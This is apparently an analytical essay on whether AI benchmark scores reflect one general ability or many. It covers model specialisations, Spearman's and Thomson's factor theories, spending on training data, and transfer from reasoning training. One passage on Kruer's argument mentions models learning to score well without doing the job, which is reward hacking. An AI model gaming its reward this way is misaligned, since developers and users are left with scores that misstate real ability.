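In September, OpenAI's flagship had the opposite profile to Claude's. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra 4 points above its general index in mathematics and 2 points below it in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 was 3 points above its own general index in software.

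Taken alone, Fable's 3-point lead over Astra in software could be chance. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the general scores of recent models extend about 3 points in each direction, so the interval for the gap between two such scores extends about 4 points if their errors are independent. Domain scores rely on fewer benchmarks, so they should be less certain. Epoch AI estimates their uncertainty partly by resampling each model's benchmark results. With only two results, this gives a very rough interval, because each resample can only contain one result twice, the other twice, or both. The lead is more believable because Claude's earlier record pointed in the same direction.

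Other measurements of the same two models give different results. OpenAI called Astra state-of-the-art in software engineering when it released the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program, and found that Astra got the same score at about 40% less cost per task. A real difference of 3 ECI points might disappear if the harness changed. That difference would raise a score of 50% by only 6 percentage points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, but by 15 on one with ARC-AGI's slope.

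### An outside check with GDPx

GDPx is a useful check because Epoch had no part in it and its tasks are new. In its first results, Gemini 4 Carbon, rather than Claude, narrowly came first in software. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. GPT-6 Astra came first in materials science and, by a wide margin, in tasks where AI improves AI.

Most of those wins are weak evidence of stable specialisation. GDPx has 206 tasks across 11 fields, or about 19 per field. If models pass or fail each task and a typical score is 20%, the standard error for one model in one field is about 9 percentage points, and about 13 for the gap between two models. Partial credit would reduce these figures somewhat. A narrow win in software is therefore close to meaningless, and with 11 fields, different models could easily win different fields by chance. But Kan and colleagues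 found that models from the same family sometimes had very similar strengths and weaknesses, which independent errors would not produce.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models that month. Bogaart and colleagues reported Fable 5.2's record ECI without a breakdown by domain, so GDPx is the better source on the newest models' profiles. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon fifth with 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon sixth with 10.1%. Astra's lead over Fable is smaller than its standard error of about 3.8 points. Its lead over Carbon is more than twice the standard error, though some of these models lost points to their safety classifiers.

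Kan and colleagues judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be bad at software engineering, two months after Epoch found a relative weakness there in GPT-6 Astra. The weakness recurred in a later model, on new tasks and in a different organisation's tests, as one would expect of a specialisation. The small number of software engineering tasks still leaves some doubt.

### Rank reversals and the gain between generations

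Rank reversals are clearer in slightly older models, whose scores are further below the tests' ceilings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within three weeks of each other in late 2025. Epoch AI gives their scores alongside the best any model had achieved by late 2026.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Best by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | 155 | 152 | 173 |
| Chess puzzles | 48% | 14% | 83% |
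| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 32% | 5% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91% | 86% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 77% | 83% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 37% | 46% | 94% |

Claude's 3-point lead in programming is in the expected direction but could be luck, since SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Its 9-point lead in factual recall is too large to be luck, at about four standard errors on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. GPT-5.2's 27-point lead in mathematics would be more than three standard errors even if the test had only 40 problems. GPT-5.2 is therefore better at mathematics and Claude is better at recalling facts, at least in the settings that Epoch used. The formula behind the ECI cannot produce both results, whatever scores it gives the two models.

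Reversals can occur even between models that differ more in overall level. On AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, Artificial Analysis scored xAI's Grok 4.6 at 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60%, although Grok's ECI is 156 and Sol's is 161, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. A 7-point gap would equal two standard errors only on a test of nearly 400 tasks, so this example is less certain than the one in mathematics and factual recall.

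The specialisations are small in ECI points compared with a year's improvement. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.1's 3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in software equals about two and a half months of progress, and Astra's 4-point lead in mathematics equals about three and a half months. Fable 5.2 then scored 10 points above Fable 5.1 on the general index, but Epoch changed its calculation that month, so the two scores may not be fully comparable. GPT-5.2's ECI was 153 in the September data and 155 later.

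Results on individual tests are more mixed. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.5 by 27 points in research mathematics, and within a year the best score was 68 points above GPT-5.2's. Opus 4.5 led by 9 points in factual recall, and the best later score was 48 points above that. The gaps of 5 points on GPQA Diamond and 3 points on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance, and the best later scores were only 6 points above the leader's. On chess puzzles, GPT-5.2 led by 34 points and the best later score was only 35 points above GPT-5.2's, so choosing the better of the two models mattered about as much as waiting a year.

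## Is the general factor one ability, or many abilities that rise together?

A strong general factor would appear if one ability lay behind every test, but also if each test drew on a large share of the same set of separate abilities, if separate abilities helped one another grow, or if developers happened to improve unrelated abilities in the same years. Psychologists have argued over such explanations of human test scores for more than a century, and tables of correlations have not settled the argument. The explanations predict different results when someone improves one ability and leaves the others alone. That experiment is hard to run on people, but AI developers do something like it whenever they train a model.

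### Spearman's common function

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's intelligence with how well they could tell apart tones, shades and weights. In a village school, the measures of intelligence correlated with the sensory measures at only 0.38 on average. Spearman blamed unreliable measurement, since the intelligence measures correlated with one another at only 0.55 and the sensory ones at only 0.25. His correction divides the first number by the square root of the product of the other two:

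$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55\times 0.25}}\approx 1.0$$

If the correction is right, whatever the intelligence measures have in common is the same thing as whatever the sensory measures have in common.

Spearman also noticed that the subjects' correlations fell in almost the same order whichever subject he compared them with. Classics had the highest correlations, followed by French, English, mathematics, telling tones apart and music. One general factor would produce this order, because each correlation would be the product of the two subjects' loadings on that factor, so the subject with the highest loading would always come first.

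Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one great common Intellective Function". He left open what the function was, and his formal statement of the law allows for a "group of Functions". He also found that similar subjects share something beyond the general function. What two Latin exercises had in common correlated at 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common, so about a quarter of what each pair shared was separate from the general function.

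### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, produced the same regular order by throwing dice. An imaginary boy's score on each test was the total of a set of dice, and some dice counted towards several tests. The correlation between two tests depends on the number of dice they share, $s$, and on the total number of dice in each, $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

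Thomson used 145 dice for ten tests. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five, so the scores had no general ingredient. One test had 20 dice and another had 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson and some students then threw the dice for a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's check for a general factor. The theoretical correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from a set that did contain a general factor. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to tell the two sets apart.

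Thomson had chosen the shared dice by hand to imitate Spearman's pattern, but random choice works too. Suppose a model has 100 independent abilities that vary equally from model to model, and each test adds up 50 of them, picked at random. A second test will on average pick half of the 50 abilities in the first, so the two tests share about 25. Their correlation is then about

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{50\times 50}}=0.5$$

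The overlap varies by chance, usually between 20 and 30 abilities, so most correlations fall between 0.4 and 0.6. A factor analysis of these tests would find a strong general factor. Each test correlates at 50/√(50 × 100), or 0.71, with the sum of all 100 abilities. By Spearman's rule, two tests that each have a loading of 0.71 on one general ability would correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5, which is also the average correlation between these tests.

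Tests correlate more strongly when they draw on more of the abilities. If each test drew on 80 of the 100 abilities, two tests would share about 64 and correlate at 0.8, close to the average of 0.79 that Zhu found among recent AI models. That much overlap is not absurd for language models, because almost every benchmark requires a model to understand written instructions, keep track of a long text and answer in the right format.

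The two explanations predict different results when a developer improves one ability. If a developer raises a true general ability by one standard deviation, every test with a loading of 0.71 rises by 0.71 standard deviations. If the developer instead raises one of the 100 separate abilities by the same amount, half of the tests don't change, and each of the others rises by only 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations.

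Thomson's idea, which psychologists call sampling theory, never became popular. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) repeat three objections from earlier writers. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although a narrow test should draw on few abilities. Second, searching a picture and searching one's memory correlate highly although they seem unrelated, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage can destroy one specific skill, whereas losing a widely shared ability should do some harm to nearly every skill. These objections are about people. The first two also assume that we can tell from the outside which abilities a test uses, and this is even harder with an AI model.

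Thomson said the mathematics left the existence of general ability "an entirely open question." He did not claim to have refuted Spearman, and he warned readers against concluding that general ability is a fiction.

### Abilities that help one another

van der Maas and colleagues offered another explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. Their comparison is with a group of lakes. Lakes with cleaner water might also have more kinds of plants and fish, so all the measurements would correlate positively. A biologist could explain this by how the parts of each lake affect one another, without looking for a single quantity that makes a lake good.

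The model borrows its equation from the study of animal populations:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its speed of growth, and $K_i$ is the level it would reach on its own. $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when $x_i$ equals $K_i$ plus the help from all the other abilities, $\sum_{j\ne i} M_{ij}x_j$.

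Suppose a child has two abilities that would reach 4 and 2 on their own. If each helps the other with a strength of 0.5, they end up at 6.67 and 5.33, which is higher and much more even. Across many children whose two natural limits are equally variable and unrelated, the final abilities will correlate at 0.8.

In such a system, raising the first ability's limit by 1 raises that ability by 1.33 and the second by 0.67. So if training a model on one subject improves its results in another, the two need not depend on a single ability, since learning either one might make the other easier to learn.

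### Skills that share a calendar

Pooling models from different years strengthens existing correlations, and it can also create a correlation between skills that neither overlap nor help each other. Suppose developers release many models in each of four years. Within any one year, skill at chemistry and skill at translation are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. But developers improve both, so the average for each skill rises from 0 in the first year to 2, 4 and 6 in the following years.

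The four averages have a variance of 5, which the two skills share, and each skill has a further variance of 1 within each year. The correlation over all four years is therefore

$$\frac{5}{5+1}=0.83$$

Researchers would find no general factor among models from the same year, but they would find a very strong one if they pooled the years. They could then use it to predict translation scores from chemistry scores quite accurately, as long as developers kept paying to improve translation. If developers stopped after the fourth year, the next models would average 8 in chemistry but still only 6 in translation.

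One factor still explained most of the common variation after Zhu adjusted for release date, so release date alone does not account for the observed correlations.

### Kearns's adjustment for model size

Model size, like the passage of time, can make separate abilities rise together if larger models do better at many unrelated things. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns studied the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The models ranged from under a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to over 140 billion. For each set of questions, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted scores from size, and then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across the sets. Adjusting for size this way lowered the average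 correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

That fall is about what one would expect if size accounted for 31% of the variation in each set of scores, since (0.64 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) is 0.48. The 31% is consistent with Kearns's curves, which accounted for between 12% and 52%. Roughly half of the variation the question sets shared was associated with size.

Kearns argues that a statistical model should treat size as something that influences abilities, because otherwise it can pass for an ability itself. His "structured capabilities model" therefore has two steps:

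$$\theta_{mk}=w_k\log n_m+\varepsilon_{mk}$$

$$y_{mb}=\sum_k L_{bk}\,\theta_{mk}+e_{mb}$$

In the first equation, $\theta_{mk}$ is capability $k$ of model $m$, and $n_m$ is the model's number of parameters. The weight $w_k$ sets how strongly the capability grows with size, and $\varepsilon_{mk}$ is how much better or worse the model is than its size implies. In the second equation, the capabilities, each weighted by its loading $L_{bk}$, combine to give the score $y_{mb}$ on question set $b$. The error $e_{mb}$ covers effects specific to that set, such as an awkward answer format. Ordinary factor analysis uses only this second equation. Kearns first corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds.

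An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the common variation. The structured model instead found three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first factor involves simple counting and parsing, the second involves some reasoning and a grasp of meaning, and the third involves tasks with many steps, which mostly the largest models do well. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was a proxy for model size.

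That conclusion goes too far. Kearns also fitted a version that converted the scores in the same way but ignored size, and it split the dominant factor almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion must therefore have caused the split. The three factors were also free to correlate, so something general could still lie behind them. And size explained less than half of the variation in the dominant factor.

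The structured model balanced fit and simplicity better than the version without size. It also predicted hidden question sets with a lower average error than a method based on principal components, 1.16 against 1.47, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Even a perfect adjustment for model size could not show how many abilities there are, because it would lower the correlations whether larger models have more of one general ability or more of 50 separate ones. Kearns makes no claim about causes, but suggests that researchers look for them by altering the parts of a model linked to particular capabilities.

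### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham's essay on "Claudiness" for Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which AI benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and a developer has to do completely separate work to improve each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

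AI ability has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo, a 2016 program for the board game go, was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

| | Deep world | Contingent world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences between equally advanced models | Small and without a pattern | Each model is strong where its developer invested |
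| A task that nobody trains for | Improves with everything else | Hardly improves |
| Developers stop paying for one domain | It keeps improving | It stalls while others improve |
| Total investment falls | Progress slows everywhere | Developers must choose which abilities to keep improving |

Claude's lasting strength in software engineering fits the contingent view, in which many abilities rise together, although Burnham considers such evidence weak. The specialisations are also small, equivalent to a few months of general progress. If the contingent view were entirely right, we might expect larger ones, unless developers all buy much the same training data, which is plausible because they compete for the same customers. Weaknesses relative to people, such as difficulty reading clocks, could occur whether the general factor is one ability or many.

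Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they cannot have seen, to find out whether the scores still follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure that a test qualifies. The obscure board game that Epoch AI used to test learning comes close to what Burnham suggests. The newest models' progress on it would be good evidence for a deep world if nobody had trained them on similar games, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone did.

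A model could be broadly capable whether it has one general ability or many separate ones. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a system's average performance over a range of tasks, and argue that engineers can aim for it without assuming that intelligence is a real underlying quantity. They imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes a hidden "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the three sports make conflicting demands. The example assumes that the demands conflict, which is the point in dispute. But the definition supports the more limited claim that success at many tasks is not by itself evidence of one ability.

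Burnham expects that in the contingent world, progress will stay broad only while investment keeps growing, because developers have to pay for "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark". He doubts that anything in principle would stop them from training on every task.

### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

A small experiment shows how training can leave gaps in a model's abilities that look bizarre from outside. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026), a language model learns the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order.

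Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sentence begins with 16 symbols that describe the starting board, then lists the tiles to move, in order, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. Bhatia picked a million random boards, had a conventional algorithm solve each one, and trained a small model from scratch to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences.

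The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 out of 3,000, it played the same moves the algorithm would have. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the model had trained on only a million.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from completion. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed when the board was already in order and it only needed to write a full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so it was not close to choosing other moves instead.

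The cause is the choice of training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards would probably not include any. Every training sentence still passed through easy positions, because every solution ends with a board that is one move from completion. But the model had learned to make that last move only after a long series of others, not at the start of a sentence.

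A person who could solve the hard boards would also solve the easy ones, because a person learns what the goal is. Imitation trained the model only to predict the algorithm's moves on the boards it saw, so its skill did not have to extend to other boards. Similarly, a model that learned many separate kinds of work by imitation could do well on most tests but have gaps wherever it lacked examples.

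But leading AI models learn from far more varied material than one puzzle, and also by trial and error. Their gaps on easy tasks seem to be much smaller. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the 544 elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, chosen partly because a failure would be surprising. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average was 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. These models can usually do the easy tasks but occasionally make mistakes, whereas Bhatia's model failed confidently on the easiest boards. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining wrong answers across all the models involved visual perception.

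### What developers pay for

Developers buy large amounts of separate training material for law, medicine and accounting, which they would have less reason to do if general training improved every ability. Much of this material is for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. A training environment might be a copy of office software, with tasks to complete and an automatic check of the results.

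The best recent figure comes from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to teach and grade AI models. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) takes these numbers from a report by The Information on Mercor's financial documents. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour for such work in October. Even if every contractor earned that much, their share would have paid for about a million hours of expert work in six months.

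Chinese developers buy similar help. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

These sums cover many kinds of data and evaluation, and spending on training environments alone is much less certain. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. The investment firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, put Anthropic's actual spending on environments for coding and computer use at tens of millions of dollars a year. It expected the company's total to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be well below $1 billion. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because one describes a plan and the other describes signed contracts. Environments seem to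 be a growing business. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reported that Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that makes them, in July 2026.

In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026), the programmer Jay Kruer argues that these costs will hold AI back. He says laboratories can teach a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success, but the model then does well only on very similar tasks. Each new field needs experts who can specify exactly what counts as good work. Otherwise the model finds ways to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Writing such specifications can cost more than doing the work, and Kruer notes that computer chip projects often have about three engineers specifying and checking a design for every one designing it. On this view, the solution of the Navier–Stokes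 problem, a famous question about fluid flow, is a poor guide to how AI will do on other work, because a mathematical theorem comes with an exact specification and a computer can check the proof.

Kruer's point about costs is stronger than his claim that models hardly generalise, which he supports mainly with examples. High spending could also occur in a deep world. Legal exercises might improve a model's reasoning in general, and a developer that already had a very able model might still pay for the last few percentage points in a profitable field. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so their gains over 18 months came from later training. This shows how much later training can add, but we can't tell from the total gain how much the models improved in subjects that the training left out.

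## Did training models to reason improve mathematics alone?

Training models to reason improved their performance well beyond mathematics, even in the first models trained this way. The gains were largest where a computer could check the answers and smallest in writing. In experiments on small models, training on mathematics helps with programming, science and conversation, though the effect varies greatly in size. A 2026 study reported that the general factor weakened once reasoning models arrived, but its figure for that period comes from only four models, too few to show a change.

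### How a model learns from checkable answers

Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* describes two stages of training a language model. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge from a huge collection of text. Post-training makes the model useful, and for reasoning models it includes a large amount of reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

The model makes several attempts at each problem. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In a common version of the method, called GRPO, each attempt then gets an "advantage", which is its reward $r_i$ minus the average reward $\bar{r}$ of all the attempts at that problem, divided by their standard deviation $s_r$:

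$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s_r}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

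The program grades only the final answer, so the model can learn any method that leads to correct answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the reasoning model o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. These habits could be useful in any subject, which is the main reason to expect reasoning training to help outside mathematics.

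The main reason to expect narrow gains from training models to reason is that the method needs an automatic way to check their answers. A mathematics problem can come with an answer key, and a computer can run a program to see whether it works. But no simple program can tell a good essay from a bad one, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained without an automatic check tend to write fluent text of low quality.

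### The case for narrow gains in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's results for o1 in September 2024 supported the view that training models to reason had narrow benefits. The gains over GPT-4o, which had no such training, were much larger in some subjects than in others.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
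| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% |

The gain in physics, which involves a lot of calculation, was more than four times the gain in biology. But the biology figure is very uncertain because the exam has only 19 biology questions, so the 7.6-point gain amounts to less than two questions.

OpenAI also asked people to choose between anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. These people preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks.

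In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models told to write out their reasoning before answering. Across 1,218 comparisons collected from 110 papers, writing out a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. In their own tests on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

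That study tested a way of prompting, though it is often cited as evidence about reasoning models. None of the comparisons show what a model learns when a developer rewards it for reasoning well.

Factual recall also seemed to benefit little. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer thinking made some models invent fewer facts and others invent more. The strongest claim in 2025 was therefore that reasoning training had hugely improved mathematics and code but hardly changed writing, factual recall or vision.

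By 2025, training models to reason had already improved more than mathematics. That year, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked the training. On mathematics and science tests, the improvement was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. A creative writing test and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, barely improved, but reasoning models did notably better on VPCT's visual puzzles. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks mostly have clear right answers, which favours reasoning models.

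The claim about factual recall has since turned out wrong, at least for simple questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separated facts a model had stored from facts it had not. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not produce directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations. The extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the words are, and writing down related facts helps it retrieve the right one.

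### Training on one subject and testing on others

OpenAI did not publish what it trained o1 on, so o1's scores cannot show whether training in one subject improves performance in another. Researchers can test this by training a small open model on a single subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been through pre-training, on 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned by reinforcement learning, guided only by the correct answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

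| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
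| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two versions were almost equally good at mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved every score in the table, although the gains in healthcare and following instructions were small.

Huan and colleagues found the same contrast in a wider set of reasoning models, nearly all trained by other groups. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by imitation did worse than the models they started from, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning did better.

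Later studies dispute how general this contrast is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Huan and colleagues trained for a relatively short time, and argues that the outcome depends on the length of training, the data and the model. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) reported that imitation could generalise as well as reinforcement learning, given enough examples from a suitable source. Neither finding undermines the evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve other abilities.

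The low starting score is a more serious problem. Huan and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions from ACPBench, and the untrained model scored 10.7%, which is worse than guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so much of its jump to 65.4% may come from learning to answer in the expected form. That would benefit users, but it is not the same as learning to plan by doing mathematics.

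In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. They then tested each copy on all four. The logic problems are about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
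| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model's mathematics scores improved by at least 18 points whatever it trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores improved a lot only when it trained on those tasks directly. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so almost any reasoning practice helped it use that knowledge. If they are right, large gains in mathematics do not show that a developer trained a model mainly on mathematics.

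The science column has the same weakness as the planning scores. The model started at about 10% on a four-option exam, where guessing gives 25%. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6%, which is still below guessing, so the gain is poor evidence of better scientific reasoning.

Training on a second subject can also undo gains in the first. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science exam. After further training on mathematics, it scored 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%.

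Other experiments gave different results about which subjects help which. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, and that in nine of twelve pairings, training in one domain improved performance in another. However, training on database queries made performance in mathematics slightly worse. *Gym-V* (2026) found little transfer among visual games that take many turns. For example, training on a game about crossing a frozen lake lowered scores on the number puzzle 2048, because a strategy that worked in one game was wrong in the other.

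*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. Its models were trained on artificial reasoning tasks and then tested on mathematics. A model trained on a mixture of tasks was better at choosing an approach suited to a problem's structure, while one trained on a single kind was better at carrying out long sequences of steps. The paper concludes that a preference for working out a problem's structure transfers, but carrying out the steps in a particular subject still requires training in that subject.

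The gains may also be smaller when a model already reasons well. *ROSS* (2026) gave a recent and much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, extra training on its own earlier attempts at coding problems. Its average competition mathematics score rose only from 74.2% to 75.0%. However, the equivalent training on mathematics improved every score the paper measured outside mathematics.

### From mathematics to conversation

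A program can check the answers to most of these tests. For conversation, developers usually use a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences to score a whole response. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training method and varying only the prompts and the reward. The last two columns show how often another AI model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's responses to those of a version of GPT-4.

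| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable mathematics problems raised the programming score as much as training on chat did, although the problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, producing 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard.

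Training on more checkable problems did not close the gap. General-Reasoner, trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Changing only the reward also made little difference (third row). The large gains in conversation required both a reward model and prompts with many possible good answers.

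Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, except on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues found that the models had learned to reason better on MATH500, not just to present their answers properly. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare from the start. Programming may be different. In a repeat of the experiment, a model twice as large scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training, well below the smaller model, and 87.2% after training on mathematics. It could probably program all along but often failed to give its answer in a usable form.

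These models are very small by 2026 standards and did not use long chains of thought. Yin and colleagues limited answers to about 3,000 tokens and did not test tasks in which a model acts over many steps. The results show that training on mathematics can improve other abilities, but not how large the effect is in a leading model.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

If reasoning training raised some abilities far more than others, scores on different tests should have become less closely correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer, reports such a decline. He grouped models by release date and ran a separate principal component analysis for each period on scores from four tests: MMLU, MATH, school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

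| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
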